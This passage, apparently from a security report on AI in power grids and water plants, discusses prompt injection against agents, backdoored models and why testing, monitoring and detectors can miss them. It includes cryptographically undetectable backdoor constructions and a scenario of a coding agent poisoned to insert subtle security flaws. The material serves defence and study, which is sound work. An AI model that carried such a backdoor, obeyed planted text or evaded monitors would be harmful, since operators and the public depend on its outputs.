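A stricter approach keeps outside text away from the model that plans. The planner sees only the user's request and chooses the tools, while a second model with no tools reads the outside text and returns the information the planner needs. Gemini had part of this design, since its agents kept their contexts private, but the calendar agent still sent event titles to the main model as free text. It could have sent only dates and times in a fixed format, which could hardly have carried an instruction, and ordinary code could have shown the titles to the user without giving them to the planner.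 Even then, a stranger can supply false data in the correct format, such as an invoice that contains no instruction but lists a thief's bank account number.

### Permissions and confirmation

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage from a successful injection, which matters most when the agent has many tools. Anthropic points out that a browser agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and an attacker who influences the agent could use any of these actions. Owners can switch off the tools they don't need. Nassi and colleagues also suggest changing permissions during a task, so that an assistant that has just read outside material can't call other agents or save anything to memory. Ordinary code can enforce this rule regardless of what the model has read. The rule would have kept the window shut, but it would also stop the assistant from acting on an email when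 the user wants it to.

Restricting an agent's permissions can prevent misuse only of capabilities its task doesn't require. Read-only access would have prevented another of the Gemini attacks, in which the user asked the calendar agent to read out events and the planted text made it delete one. But an assistant that only gives advice, such as the one that rates alerts in a security operations centre, has no dangerous tool to remove, because the harm comes from its advice.

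The remaining safeguard is for the agent to ask a person before doing anything important. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that sets when they must pause for the user's approval, for example before some purchases. It tested the policy on difficult office tasks with ambiguous instructions, which are a different problem from injection. The policy reduced unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra still made unauthorised transactions under the policy, though the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%.

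One likely reason is that the model has to recognise when the policy applies. The policy also reaches the model as text, through the same channel an attacker can use. A confirmation step in ordinary code is harder to bypass with text, because the code can hold every command to open a window until the user presses a button. The step should show the user the command itself rather than the model's description of it, which an attacker who controls the model can also influence.

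People can still approve the wrong thing. Someone who sees fifty requests a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to require confirmation only for actions that are damaging or hard to undo. Even a careful reviewer can be misled by false evidence. In the water company example, a technician asked to approve silencing the pump's alarm may check the maintenance notes and find the contractor's note there.

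## Why testing and monitoring can miss the change

Testing a model before it goes into use and monitoring it afterwards cover far more cases than a person approving requests one at a time. But both can miss a change in behaviour that appears only under a rare condition, falls within the model's normal range of error, or looks like an accidental error to the people who see it.

### A rare condition

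Imagine that a tester tries inputs at random, and that a share p of all inputs meets the condition that sets off a backdoor. The chance that n tests include at least one such input is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the probability p that a single test finds the backdoor is one in a million, 100,000 tests have about a 9.5% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 3/p tests, or three million.

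This assumes that the tester draws inputs independently from the same mix the model will meet in use, that the backdoor works every time, and that somebody notices the wrong answer. If the backdoor works half the time, the tester needs six million inputs. Noticing wrong answers can take the most time. To check the model that sorts insulators into sound and cracked, an engineer has to work out the right answer for each photograph. At ten seconds each, three million photographs would take one person about four years of full-time work.

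The attacker also chooses the condition that triggers the backdoor, and it may never occur in ordinary data. If no photograph in the grid company's archive shows a small blue tag beside an insulator, tests drawn from that archive will not reveal the backdoor, however many are run.

Some backdoors are easier to trigger in testing than this suggests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful responses in backdoored language models. If 29 other conditions, each as rare as the trigger, had the same effect, 100,000 tests would have about a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once, instead of 9.5%.

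A tester who suspects that the trigger is an object near the insulator can take her own photographs with tags, ribbons and stickers in the picture. If one in a hundred of these sets off the backdoor, 299 photographs give her the same 95% chance of finding it as three million random ones.

### Within normal error

A backdoor usually causes large errors on very few inputs. An attacker can instead cause a small error on every input, which is hard to tell apart from the errors the model makes anyway.

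Take a power company whose daily demand forecasts are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 3% of demand. An attacker then makes every forecast 1% too low. The average error over n days has a standard deviation of 3%/√n, so the bias stands out more clearly as the days pass. To detect it with a one-sided test, the company needs

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 3 / 1)² ≈ 56 days.

The 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 gives the company an 80% chance of catching the bias. After 56 days, the company raises an alarm if the forecasts have averaged more than 0.66% too low.

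The calculation assumes that each day's error is independent of the day before, that the errors roughly follow a bell curve, and that the company knows their normal spread from a clean period. It also assumes a single test at the end. A company that tests every day and stops at the first alarm will get more false alarms than 5%, unless it raises the threshold. The same formula gives the time needed in other situations:

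| Situation | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1% bias every day | 56 days |
| 0.5% bias every day | 223 days |
| 1% bias every day, but each day's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's | About 167 days |
| 1% bias on Mondays only, and the company averages all days | About 7.5 years |
| 1% bias on Mondays only, and the company looks at Mondays separately | 56 Mondays, or about 13 months |
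| 1% bias every day, and the company compares the forecasts with those of a clean older model | 7 days |

The last row assumes that the difference between the two models' forecasts normally has a standard deviation of only 1%. That is plausible because an unexpected cold spell causes similar errors in both forecasts, so most of the error cancels when the company subtracts one from the other. A company can run an old forecasting model alongside the new one at little cost, and doing so shortens the wait more than any other change in the table.

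None of this helps against an attacker who needs the forecast to be wrong on only one day, because a single day gives only one error and averaging needs many. A forecast that is 6% too low is off by two standard deviations, and chance alone makes the forecast at least that much too low on about eight days a year.

### An honest mistake

Someone who notices that a forecast was 6% too low still has to decide whether to suspect an attack. Suppose attackers strike on one day in 10,000 and always cause an error of at least this size. Over 10,000 days, about 228 such errors would occur by chance and one would come from an attack. A company that always blamed the weather would therefore be right almost every time, but it would miss the attack.

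Banerjee and Aarne's report opens with an invented case that combines all three ways of hiding. In 2028, spies poison a coding agent so that it adds security flaws only to software that looks American. The flaws are subtle, such as an oversight in how a program checks a login, and they are rare enough to stay within the normal range for AI-written code. A reviewer who found one would probably fix it and move on. The developer takes nine months to discover the attack.

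### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

Better tests would expose many backdoors, but not all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone who trains a model for a customer can plant a backdoor the customer has no practical way of finding. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

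"Undetectable" here means that, given a model from either the honest or the dishonest training procedure, no efficient algorithm can identify which procedure produced it noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A detector with unlimited computing time might succeed. The guarantee also depends on what the customer can see.

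A customer with *black-box* access can only submit inputs and read the answers. In that case, an attacker can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any classifier. The attacker adds a component that reads one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. Nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a valid signature, so the customer can't find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. In the formula for random testing, p is so small that no realistic number of tests is likely to reveal the backdoor.

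The black-box proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. But a customer who can inspect the network might spot the extra component, since Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it.

With *white-box* access, the customer has all the weights, and in this proof the training data as well. The result covers much simpler models. One is a network with a single hidden layer, which classifies an input x by the sign of

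Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ from the data. The dishonest trainer runs the same algorithm on the same data, but his gᵢ and bᵢ contain a hidden regularity. When he adds his secret key to an input, every cosine shifts by about half a turn and changes sign, which flips the answer. To distinguish his numbers from random ones, a detector would have to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard enough to base new encryption on. Goldwasser and colleagues use the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA in a similar construction for a second simple network.

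Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their proofs support the narrower claim that an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient detector finds. Most attackers may not build one like this, and a scanner can still catch cruder backdoors. The white-box proofs don't cover large language models, or other deep networks in which training adjusts every layer. The researchers call that part of their work a proof of concept and leave open whether those backdoors would survive further training. None of the proofs shows that a model in use contains an undetectable backdoor.

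A defender may also be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. One method adds different random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers, so that a tiny change to the input can no longer flip the result. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, but more noise makes the model less accurate for everyone.

The attacker in these proofs controls the training process or the finished model. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. If a backdoor enters only through the labels on poisoned examples, the model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender who has the model's weights and the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is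 too hard for the defender to learn this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

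This result assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which access to the weights doesn't automatically provide. The theorem is therefore of limited use for checking a newly downloaded model for backdoors. It is more useful after an attack, when the defender can learn from recorded inputs that set off the backdoor.

### What detectors have achieved

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to test how well people can detect backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of rounds that began in 2020. For each round, the organisers trained some models with backdoors and some without. They published some of these models for practice and kept the rest on a NIST server. Research teams submitted detectors that could examine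 a model's weights and had to estimate the probability that it contained a backdoor.

Two approaches dominated. *Weight analysis* looks for unusual statistical patterns in the weights. It is fast but worked less well on large models. *Trigger inversion* searches for a pattern that pushes the model towards the same answer on many different inputs. It takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful.

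The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best trigger-inversion results were 0.91 for image classifiers in the first round and between 0.92 and 0.95 for text models in 2021. In a 2024 round on models that monitor network traffic for intrusions, the listed result was 0.71. Two teams scored 1.00 on large language models in the same year.

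A detector with an AUC of 0.91 is less useful to a buyer than it sounds, because the buyer has to choose a threshold and accept the false alarms that come with it. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed two bell curves of equal width, this detector would catch about 60% of backdoored models at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones.

The perfect scores on language models came from an easy version of the problem. The organisers had fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to respond to fixed trigger sentences with other fixed sentences. One of the winning detectors, BAIT from Purdue University's team, searches for the planted response rather than the trigger. It tries each possible first token and checks whether the model then completes a particular sentence with unusual confidence. This method suits fixed responses, but an assistant that rates chosen alerts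 as minor has no fixed sentence to find.

The organisers also tried the four leading detectors on language models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe today's large language models as an unsolved security problem.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models whose weights are public. It relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner has the model generate text without a prompt, collects recurring phrases, and checks whether any behaves like a trigger. According to TechRadar's *As adoption grows, confidence in safeguards must rise with it*, two of the signs of a trigger are that the model's attention isolates the phrase from the rest of the prompt and that its output becomes less random.

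According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In a harder test, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models.

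Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 21% of clean models, it would flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. The rate matters a great deal to anyone who scans a public repository. If 10 of 10,000 models have backdoors, a scanner that catches 88% of them finds about nine. If it also wrongly flags just 1% of the clean models, it produces about 100 false alarms, so only about one in twelve flagged models has a backdoor.

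The scanner's first step may also fail for backdoors that aren't triggered by a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried that step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short texts the model generated was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The test was small and came from researchers with a rival method, but the result is unsurprising, because a style of writing has no fixed wording for a model to memorise.

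Other audits look for a hidden objective instead of a trigger. Some auditors can only question the model, while others also have its weights or training data. In tests in 2026 on models trained to favour a particular politician, auditors who could only question the models mostly failed, though they did better when they knew which politician to ask about.

Owners can also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that uses this activity to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. In TrojAI's language models, the median probe had an AUC of 0.993 at its best layer, but those probes were trained on inputs containing the known triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes with an AUC above 0.99 in other test models, and some of those probes needed no example of the trigger. If such probes work as well on models an attacker has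 built, an operator could stop a harmful answer without learning what caused it.

### Tracing a wrong answer

Suppose the insulator model labels a cracked insulator "sound", and the log contains only the time and that label. Someone may have poisoned the training data, edited the weights, flipped a bit in memory or attached something to the insulator, or the model may have made a mistake. The log entry would look the same in each case.

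An investigator can narrow down the cause by rerunning the same input and changing one thing at a time. This is possible only if the log contains the exact input, model version and settings. For a language model, the log must also contain the documents and stored notes that the model read.

| What the investigator changes | What to suspect if the answer is now right |
|---|---|
| Loads a trusted copy of the same weights into a clean installation | Tampering in memory or in the code around the model |
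| Removes the retrieved documents and stored notes | Prompt injection or a poisoned document |
| Replaces the sensor reading or photograph with an independent one | A false or doctored input |
| Uses an earlier version of the model | Something that changed between the versions, whether poisoned data, an edit or ordinary training |

If the answer stays wrong every time, the model may have an ordinary weakness, or the backdoor may be older than the earliest saved version. Language models often choose words partly at random, so the investigator has to repeat each run several times before trusting a difference. The operator should keep the log on a separate machine, because an attacker who can feed operators false readings, as the Stuxnet attackers did, may also be able to falsify records.

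Finding a trigger doesn't prove that somebody planted it. TrojAI's detectors kept flagging clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these *natural trojans*, and an attacker can exploit them much like planted ones. Microsoft warns that "benign failures" in development can also produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as an altered file, a login at an odd hour, or a batch of training examples that share the same strange phrase.

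Finding out who was responsible is harder still. Nobody has firmly attributed even fast16, though analysts could read its instructions. A model's weights contain far fewer clues, because they are set by the training algorithm, which can process a spy's poisoned examples in the same way as everyone else's. A trigger that names a company or a country may suggest a motive, but an attacker could choose one that points to somebody else.

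The person who uses a backdoor may not be the one who planted it. In Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box construction, anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can work out the key and use it on other inputs. The signature-based version doesn't have this weakness. That also makes its use easier to link to the backdoor's owner, because a valid signature is good evidence that the input came from someone with the private key.

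### When an earlier model helps

Restoring an earlier version fixes a compromised model if the harmful change is in the weights, the owner has kept a version from before the change, and a trusted hash shows that nobody has altered that version since. When these conditions hold, a grid company can replace its insulator model in minutes.

The difficult part is knowing which saved version to go back to. If the company has an input that reliably causes the wrong answer, it can test that input on the middle version, discard the half of the sequence that can't contain the change, and repeat. For 64 saved versions this takes six tests, provided every version after the change gives the wrong answer. But a backdoor can stay hidden until later training, as it did in Hu and colleagues' agents, so a cautious company would go back to before the suspect data arrived, not just to the last version that gave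 the right answer.

Restoring an earlier model doesn't help if the fault is outside the weights, or if the backdoor was already in the general model a vendor started from. If the company restores an old version but then trains it on the same poisoned photographs, the backdoor will probably return.

Old versions also have drawbacks. A demand forecast from two years ago doesn't account for the new data centre on the edge of town, and an older language model is usually easier to hijack by prompt injection. For some tasks, a simple rule is a safer stopgap than an outdated model. The grid company could also have an engineer review every insulator photograph for a week, but an operator with thousands of decisions a minute couldn't have people review each one.

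Repairing the current model would avoid these costs, but nobody can yet do it dependably. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of the model's ability kept).

In the round on language models, the best entry in one snapshot of the leaderboard scored about 0.52. A repair that cut the attack success rate from 100% to 48% without loss of ability would get the same score. Finding where a model recognises the trigger may not be enough to do better. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and found internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not always control the response. Suppressing certain other features stopped the triggered behaviour. This is promising, but the backdoors only made the models switch languages, and the researchers knew the triggers.

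*Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions a specialised training method that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Even so, Reese and colleagues warn that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. For a small model with well-documented data, retraining from scratch may be simpler than proving a repair has worked.

Replacing the model also doesn't undo what it has already done. In Banerjee and Aarne's story, nine months of American software contains code from the compromised agent, and companies have to rewrite much of it because they can't separate the safe parts from the rest. A bank with a backdoored fraud filter has a smaller version of this problem. If the bank recorded which version of the filter scored each payment, it can at least limit its checks to payments the compromised version let through.

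## From a wrong output to a physical effect

An attacker who controls a model's output can cause a physical effect only if a command reaches a machine and the machine then runs wrongly for long enough to cause damage or a shortage. The number of steps between the output and the effect depends on what the model is used for.

### Where learned models sit

Infrastructure companies run their physical processes with operational technology (OT), the computers, sensors and controllers used in power grids, water plants and traffic signals. Engineers often describe OT in levels, from the sensors and valves at level 0 to the office network at levels 4 and 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, give examples of AI at each level in joint guidance with seven other agencies. The last column of the table below adds who would normally act on the AI's output.

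| Level | What the model does | Who or what acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1: local controllers | Detects local faults, balances loads, helps to keep equipment in a safe state | Often the controller itself |
| 2: supervision of one process | Looks for early signs of equipment trouble | An operator who receives an alert |
| 3: supervision of a whole site | Predicts when equipment needs maintenance, recommends actions | Operators and maintenance planners |
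| 4 and 5: office network | Analyses exported plant data, improves business processes | Engineers, managers and security analysts |

Predictive models usually run at the lower levels and language models in the offices. Some modern controllers already run small pre-trained models, and vendors sell devices with built-in models that predict how a grid's frequency will change. The guidance names no plants and lists established and potential uses together, so readers cannot tell from it how common each use is.

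Direct control of a large process by a learned model is still mostly at the research stage. *RL2Grid* (2025) is a set of simulated grid-control tasks designed with major transmission operators, the companies that run high-voltage networks. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the gap between such simulations and real grids as a significant challenge. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) describes a controller trained to set the chlorine dose at five stations in a simulated water network. Language-model assistants for grid control rooms also exist as research systems, and *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) cites several, including eGridGPT and GridMind.

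Transport is further ahead. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, and their models turn readings from cameras and other sensors into steering and braking. A misread sign can affect the car within a second, whereas a demand forecast that is too low may go through a day of planning before it affects anyone.

### From output to protection

The table follows two invented attacks, one on a utility's demand forecast and one on a learned controller that sets chlorine doses.

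| Link | What the attacker needs on the grid | What the attacker needs in the water network | What can stop him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The forecast comes out low | The model asks for too little chlorine | Comparison with another model or with independent data |
| Decision | The utility buys too little power | The control program accepts the dose | An engineer's judgement, or a rule that rejects odd values |
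| Command | Too few power stations receive orders to run | The dosing pump slows down | Fixed limits on commands |
| Physical process | Demand exceeds supply | Chlorine runs low before anyone corrects it | Reserves, storage and time |
| Protection | Relays fail to limit the damage | The alarm on a separate chlorine meter stays silent | Devices that use their own measurements |

A command can fail even after it reaches the right machine. *PLCBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can turn access to an industrial controller into lasting physical effects, points out that a valid command may be irrelevant to the process. The controller's own program may overwrite it a moment later, or the effect may be too brief to matter.

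If the five links were independent and an attacker had a 50% chance of getting past each one, the attack would succeed about 3% of the time. But the links are often not independent. If the engineer, the control program and the alarm all rely on the same sensor, falsifying its readings gets the attacker past all three.

### A forecast that comes out low

Imagine that a utility needs 10,000 megawatts (MW) at six tomorrow evening, and an honest forecast would say so. The utility buys whatever its model forecasts and holds another 500 MW in reserve. If an attacker makes the forecast too low by a share e, then

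shortage = e × 10,000 − 500,

or zero if the result is negative. A forecast 3% too low leaves 300 MW uncovered, which the reserve absorbs. At 6% the gap is 600 MW, and the utility is 100 MW short.

This assumes that nobody updates the forecast. In practice, utilities update it through the day with recent meter readings, which by mid-afternoon would show demand well above plan. Operators could then buy more power or start a power station that can run at short notice.

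| What happens | Gap before using the reserve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast 3% too low | 300 MW | 200 MW of reserve left |
| Forecast 6% too low | 600 MW | 100 MW short |
| Forecast 6% too low, operators buy 400 MW in the afternoon | 200 MW | 300 MW of reserve left |
| Forecast 3% too low, and a 400 MW power station fails | 700 MW | 200 MW short |

Even the smaller error matters, as the last row shows. Utilities hold reserves partly in case a power station fails, and a false forecast uses up some of those reserves before any station has failed.

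Even without an attack, this utility's forecast would be more than 5% too low on about 17 days a year by chance, assuming the 3% standard deviation from the earlier monitoring example. If the 500 MW reserve were its only remedy, it would run short on all of those days. A utility that reliably meets demand must therefore have better forecasts or other remedies, and an attacker has to overcome those as well. He could try to falsify the later forecasts too, which is easier if they come from the same model.

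A shortage of 100 MW is also only 1% of demand. If nothing else worked, the utility could cut off a small share of its customers at a time. That would do real harm, particularly to anyone who depends on medical equipment at home, but it would be far less severe than a collapse of the grid.

In a simulation from *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), an attacker altered the temperature forecasts that a utility's model used to predict demand. When this lowered the demand forecast, the utility had to cut off some customers on 19 or 22 of the 70 days simulated, depending on the attack method. Attacks that raised the forecast led the utility to schedule and pay for more generation than it needed.

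### Experiments on simulated grids and water plants

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, planted a backdoor in models that forecast solar power and other small local energy sources. A planning program uses these forecasts to decide when to charge batteries, when to buy power from the wider grid and how to keep voltages in range. The attacker can see the inputs and outputs of both programs, but not the forecasting model's weights. The attacker must also be able to poison the training data and later place the trigger in the recent readings the model uses. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic, but few outsiders would have that much access to a utility.

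The researchers tested the attack on four standard simulated grids with 13 to 123 connection points. In the most complex planning task, the triggered forecasts raised operating costs to an average of 27.8% above those of the best possible plan, compared with 3.1% for a clean model. The attack had much less effect on voltages, with the share outside the permitted range rising from 0.14% to 0.48%. Without the trigger, the poisoned model was almost as accurate as a clean one, with an average error about 6% larger on the 33-point grid.

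In a case study on that grid, the model predicted too much solar power, so the battery stored too little energy beforehand. The grid then had to buy power at the evening peak price and interrupt the charging of electric cars. The settings of two kinds of voltage-control equipment didn't change. When the researchers removed the option to interrupt charging, the planning program found no workable schedule. They describe this as a severe security failure, but failing to find a schedule is not yet an outage, and they acknowledge that the outcome depends on the utility's equipment. The data had one value every 15 minutes, but protective relays can act in a fraction of a second, so the experiment can't show whether they would have contained the damage.

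The attack that distorts the forecast most is not necessarily the most harmful. Another attack in the same study moved the forecast further from the truth but harmed the grid less, because the errors came at less important times. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) reports a similar result for a learned voltage controller. Of two attacks on the controller's measurements, one lowered its overall score more than the other but caused fewer voltage violations. A defender who ranks attacks by how much they reduce a model's accuracy may therefore prioritise the less harmful ones.

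The reserve matters most when a grid has little of it, as after a blackout. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) describes an attacker who tampers with the weather data that a utility buys from an outside supplier. The utility's model uses the data to forecast demand, and a planning program then decides which customers to reconnect at each stage. The attacker can query the forecasting model but doesn't know its weights.

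The researchers used a simulated grid with 123 connection points, divided into four islands that restart separately. One island recovered fully despite the attack. In the other three, the attacker had to change only four to eight weather values to make a stage of the plan fail, which left 1%, 22% and 81% of demand without power. In the worst case, the plan allowed for 2,822 kilowatts and customers needed 2,844, a difference of 0.8%. The same island had absorbed an almost identical error one stage earlier, before a limit on how quickly its main power sources could raise their output came into force.

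These alarming figures depend as much on the plan as on the attack. The study assumed that the forecast would have been accurate without tampering, but demand after a blackout is very hard to predict, because heaters and refrigerators all start at once. The study itself put the initial surge at 24 to 133% above normal demand, depending on the type of building and the time of day. A plan that can't cope with an error of 0.8% would probably fail without an attacker too. The simulation also tested a fixed plan, while a real crew could reconnect fewer customers and try again. It checked whether supply could meet demand at each stage but didn't model protective relays.

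Learned controllers that act directly can perform badly when someone tampers with their readings. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested an agent that relieves overloaded lines on a simulated grid with 14 connection points. When a second learned program altered the values the agent received, all three measures of the agent's performance fell below 30% of their normal level. The simulator, Grid2Op, includes a simple form of protection that disconnects lines that stay overloaded. But such a small grid has few alternative routes for power, so the result may not carry over to a national network.

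Water researchers can also use small working plants such as SWaT, a testbed that purifies five gallons of water a minute in six stages with 51 sensors and actuators (*Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, 2026). In *Baiting AI* (2026), Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues report that an AI-assisted attacker in a realistic water-treatment setup slowly wore out equipment and lowered water quality while evading learned detectors. This wear resembles what Stuxnet's earlier routine did to the centrifuges at Natanz.

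### Advice and automatic action

A person can refuse an AI system's advice, which is a real safeguard if she has time to check it, information the attacker hasn't tampered with, and the authority to overrule the system. Control room operators may have none of these during an emergency.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical case of this kind. A transmission operator buys an AI assistant that helps staff investigate incidents and plan maintenance. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, old incident reports, notes about the grid's layout and vendor bulletins. An attacker alters one of these sources or a model update. During an incident, the assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure.

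The operator is short of time, tired of alerts and missing some of the facts, so she accepts the wrong output. Her action may change protection settings or the assumptions behind the plan for the power stations, straining neighbouring parts of the grid. Authorised employees give every command involved. Other programs may then reuse the same false information, which makes the fault harder to find.

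People's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily is called *automation bias*, and it predates AI. Thapa and colleagues argue that language models make it worse because their answers are persuasive. An operator also has a practical reason to follow a reasonable-looking recommendation, because a mistake is easier to explain to her manager if she followed the recommendation than if she ignored it.

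Letting an AI system act automatically avoids relying on a tired operator, but it also means nobody can reject a wrong output before it takes effect. A controller that adjusts voltages every few seconds can make hundreds of changes before anyone looks at the screen. The official guidance therefore advises operators to limit the use of AI for active control without human involvement.

Advice isn't always safer than direct control, though. An automatic voltage controller can move only the equipment connected to it, while bad advice can lead an operator to do anything they have permission to do, including switching off an alarm. A fixed rule in ordinary code also works equally well at any hour, while an operator may be tired at four in the morning. When a decision can wait for hours, such as buying tomorrow's power, the utility can easily have a person check it. When a decision must be made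 within seconds, the utility has to set limits on the controller in advance.

### One model at many sites

A utility that runs short of power can often borrow from its neighbours. Suppose three utilities each have 10,000 MW of demand and 500 MW in reserve. If one utility's forecast is 6% too low, it needs 600 MW more than it planned for. Its reserve leaves it 100 MW short, and the other two can lend it up to 1,000 MW. If all three use the same compromised model and meet its trigger on the same evening, they need 1,800 MW more than they planned for. Their combined reserve is 1,500 MW, so they are 300 MW short and none of them has power to lend.

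The attacker in the second case had to compromise only one model. Thapa and colleagues warn that any shared document collection, software library or update channel could also spread the same fault to companies that otherwise have nothing in common. They also list a possible chain in which a poisoned forecast causes a planning error, relays disconnect equipment in a cascade, and several systems lose power.

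The evidence for such cascades is thin, as they acknowledge. Of the 226 sources they kept after screening, only 23 dealt with how failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. This shows that the spread of failures has been studied much less, but it doesn't show that cascades are rare, because the figures count publications rather than incidents.

Utilities that use the same forecasting model won't necessarily suffer the same failure. Each may have fine-tuned the model on local data, and a trigger that depends on one region's weather won't appear everywhere at once. A shared supplier can also withdraw a bad model from every customer in an afternoon, once somebody has noticed the problem. To protect itself before then, a utility could keep an older model from another source and agree with its neighbours not to all use the same backup.

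### Fixed limits and independent checks

The learned chlorine controller could choose any dose from 0 to 10,000 milligrams per litre, which is harmless in a simulator. A real plant would put a hand-written limit between the model and the pump:

dose applied = min(max(dose requested, lowest allowed), highest allowed).

If the plant allows 0.5 to 2 milligrams per litre and the model outputs a dose of 50, the pump delivers 2. If the model outputs zero, the pump delivers 0.5. The plant can also limit how fast the dose changes. At 0.1 milligrams per litre every ten minutes, a move from 1 to 2 takes 100 minutes, during which a technician may notice the change. These limits work whatever the attacker did to the model, because they apply to its output regardless of the cause.

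Limits on the controller's commands can't catch a harmful command inside the permitted range. In the simulated water network, contamination sometimes enters, and the controller has to infer where and when from its usual readings. An attacker could make it hold the chlorine dose at 0.5 when it should rise to 2. Raising the lower limit would reduce this risk but add chlorine that the water normally doesn't need. A strict limit on how fast the dose can change would slow the response to real contamination.

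An attacker who can rewrite the controller's program can also remove a limit stored there. A pump that is physically too small to overdose the water doesn't have this weakness.

A *safety system* goes further than a limit on commands. It has its own sensors, controller and way to stop the process, such as a valve that closes when pressure gets too high. Protective relays on a power grid similarly disconnect a line or generator when their measurements cross a threshold. These systems usually follow simple rules that engineers can test fully, which they can't do with a large learned model.

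*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) used a simulated local grid to show that the independence of checks matters more than their number. In the simulation, an AI agent or another program asks to let solar panels export more power, and an automatic check calculates whether voltages would stay within 5% of their normal value. The attacker controls the solar systems' reported readings and knows the utility's model of the grid, but can't alter the utility's own instruments or customers' smart meters. The attacker's readings agree with each other, as in the false-data attack on state estimation.

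A check that used the same data as the agent approved 95% of unsafe requests, although it also looked for bad data. A second check, which added separate smart-meter readings, approved 3.1% but also refused 22% of safe requests. Attacks designed to beat the second check got about 20% of unsafe requests past it. Xia placed all 1,654 requests close to the voltage limit to make the test hard, so the rates would differ in daily use. The unsafe requests exceeded the limit by at most 1.5% of normal voltage, which might not damage anything.

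Xia also had language-model agents decide whether to approve the requests. The agents often compared the data with the smart-meter readings without being told to. But a planted note or an error in the grid records still led them to approve unsafe requests, and the enforced check then blocked nearly all of these. The agents' own comparisons are useful, but an attacker may be able to get an agent to skip them.

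### Triton and the last barrier

Safety systems are also computers that can be attacked. In 2017, attackers got into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached an engineering computer connected to the plant's safety controllers, Triconex units made by Schneider Electric. Their malware, Triton, could read and replace the program inside these controllers. FireEye, a security firm that investigated the attack, judged with moderate confidence that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage.

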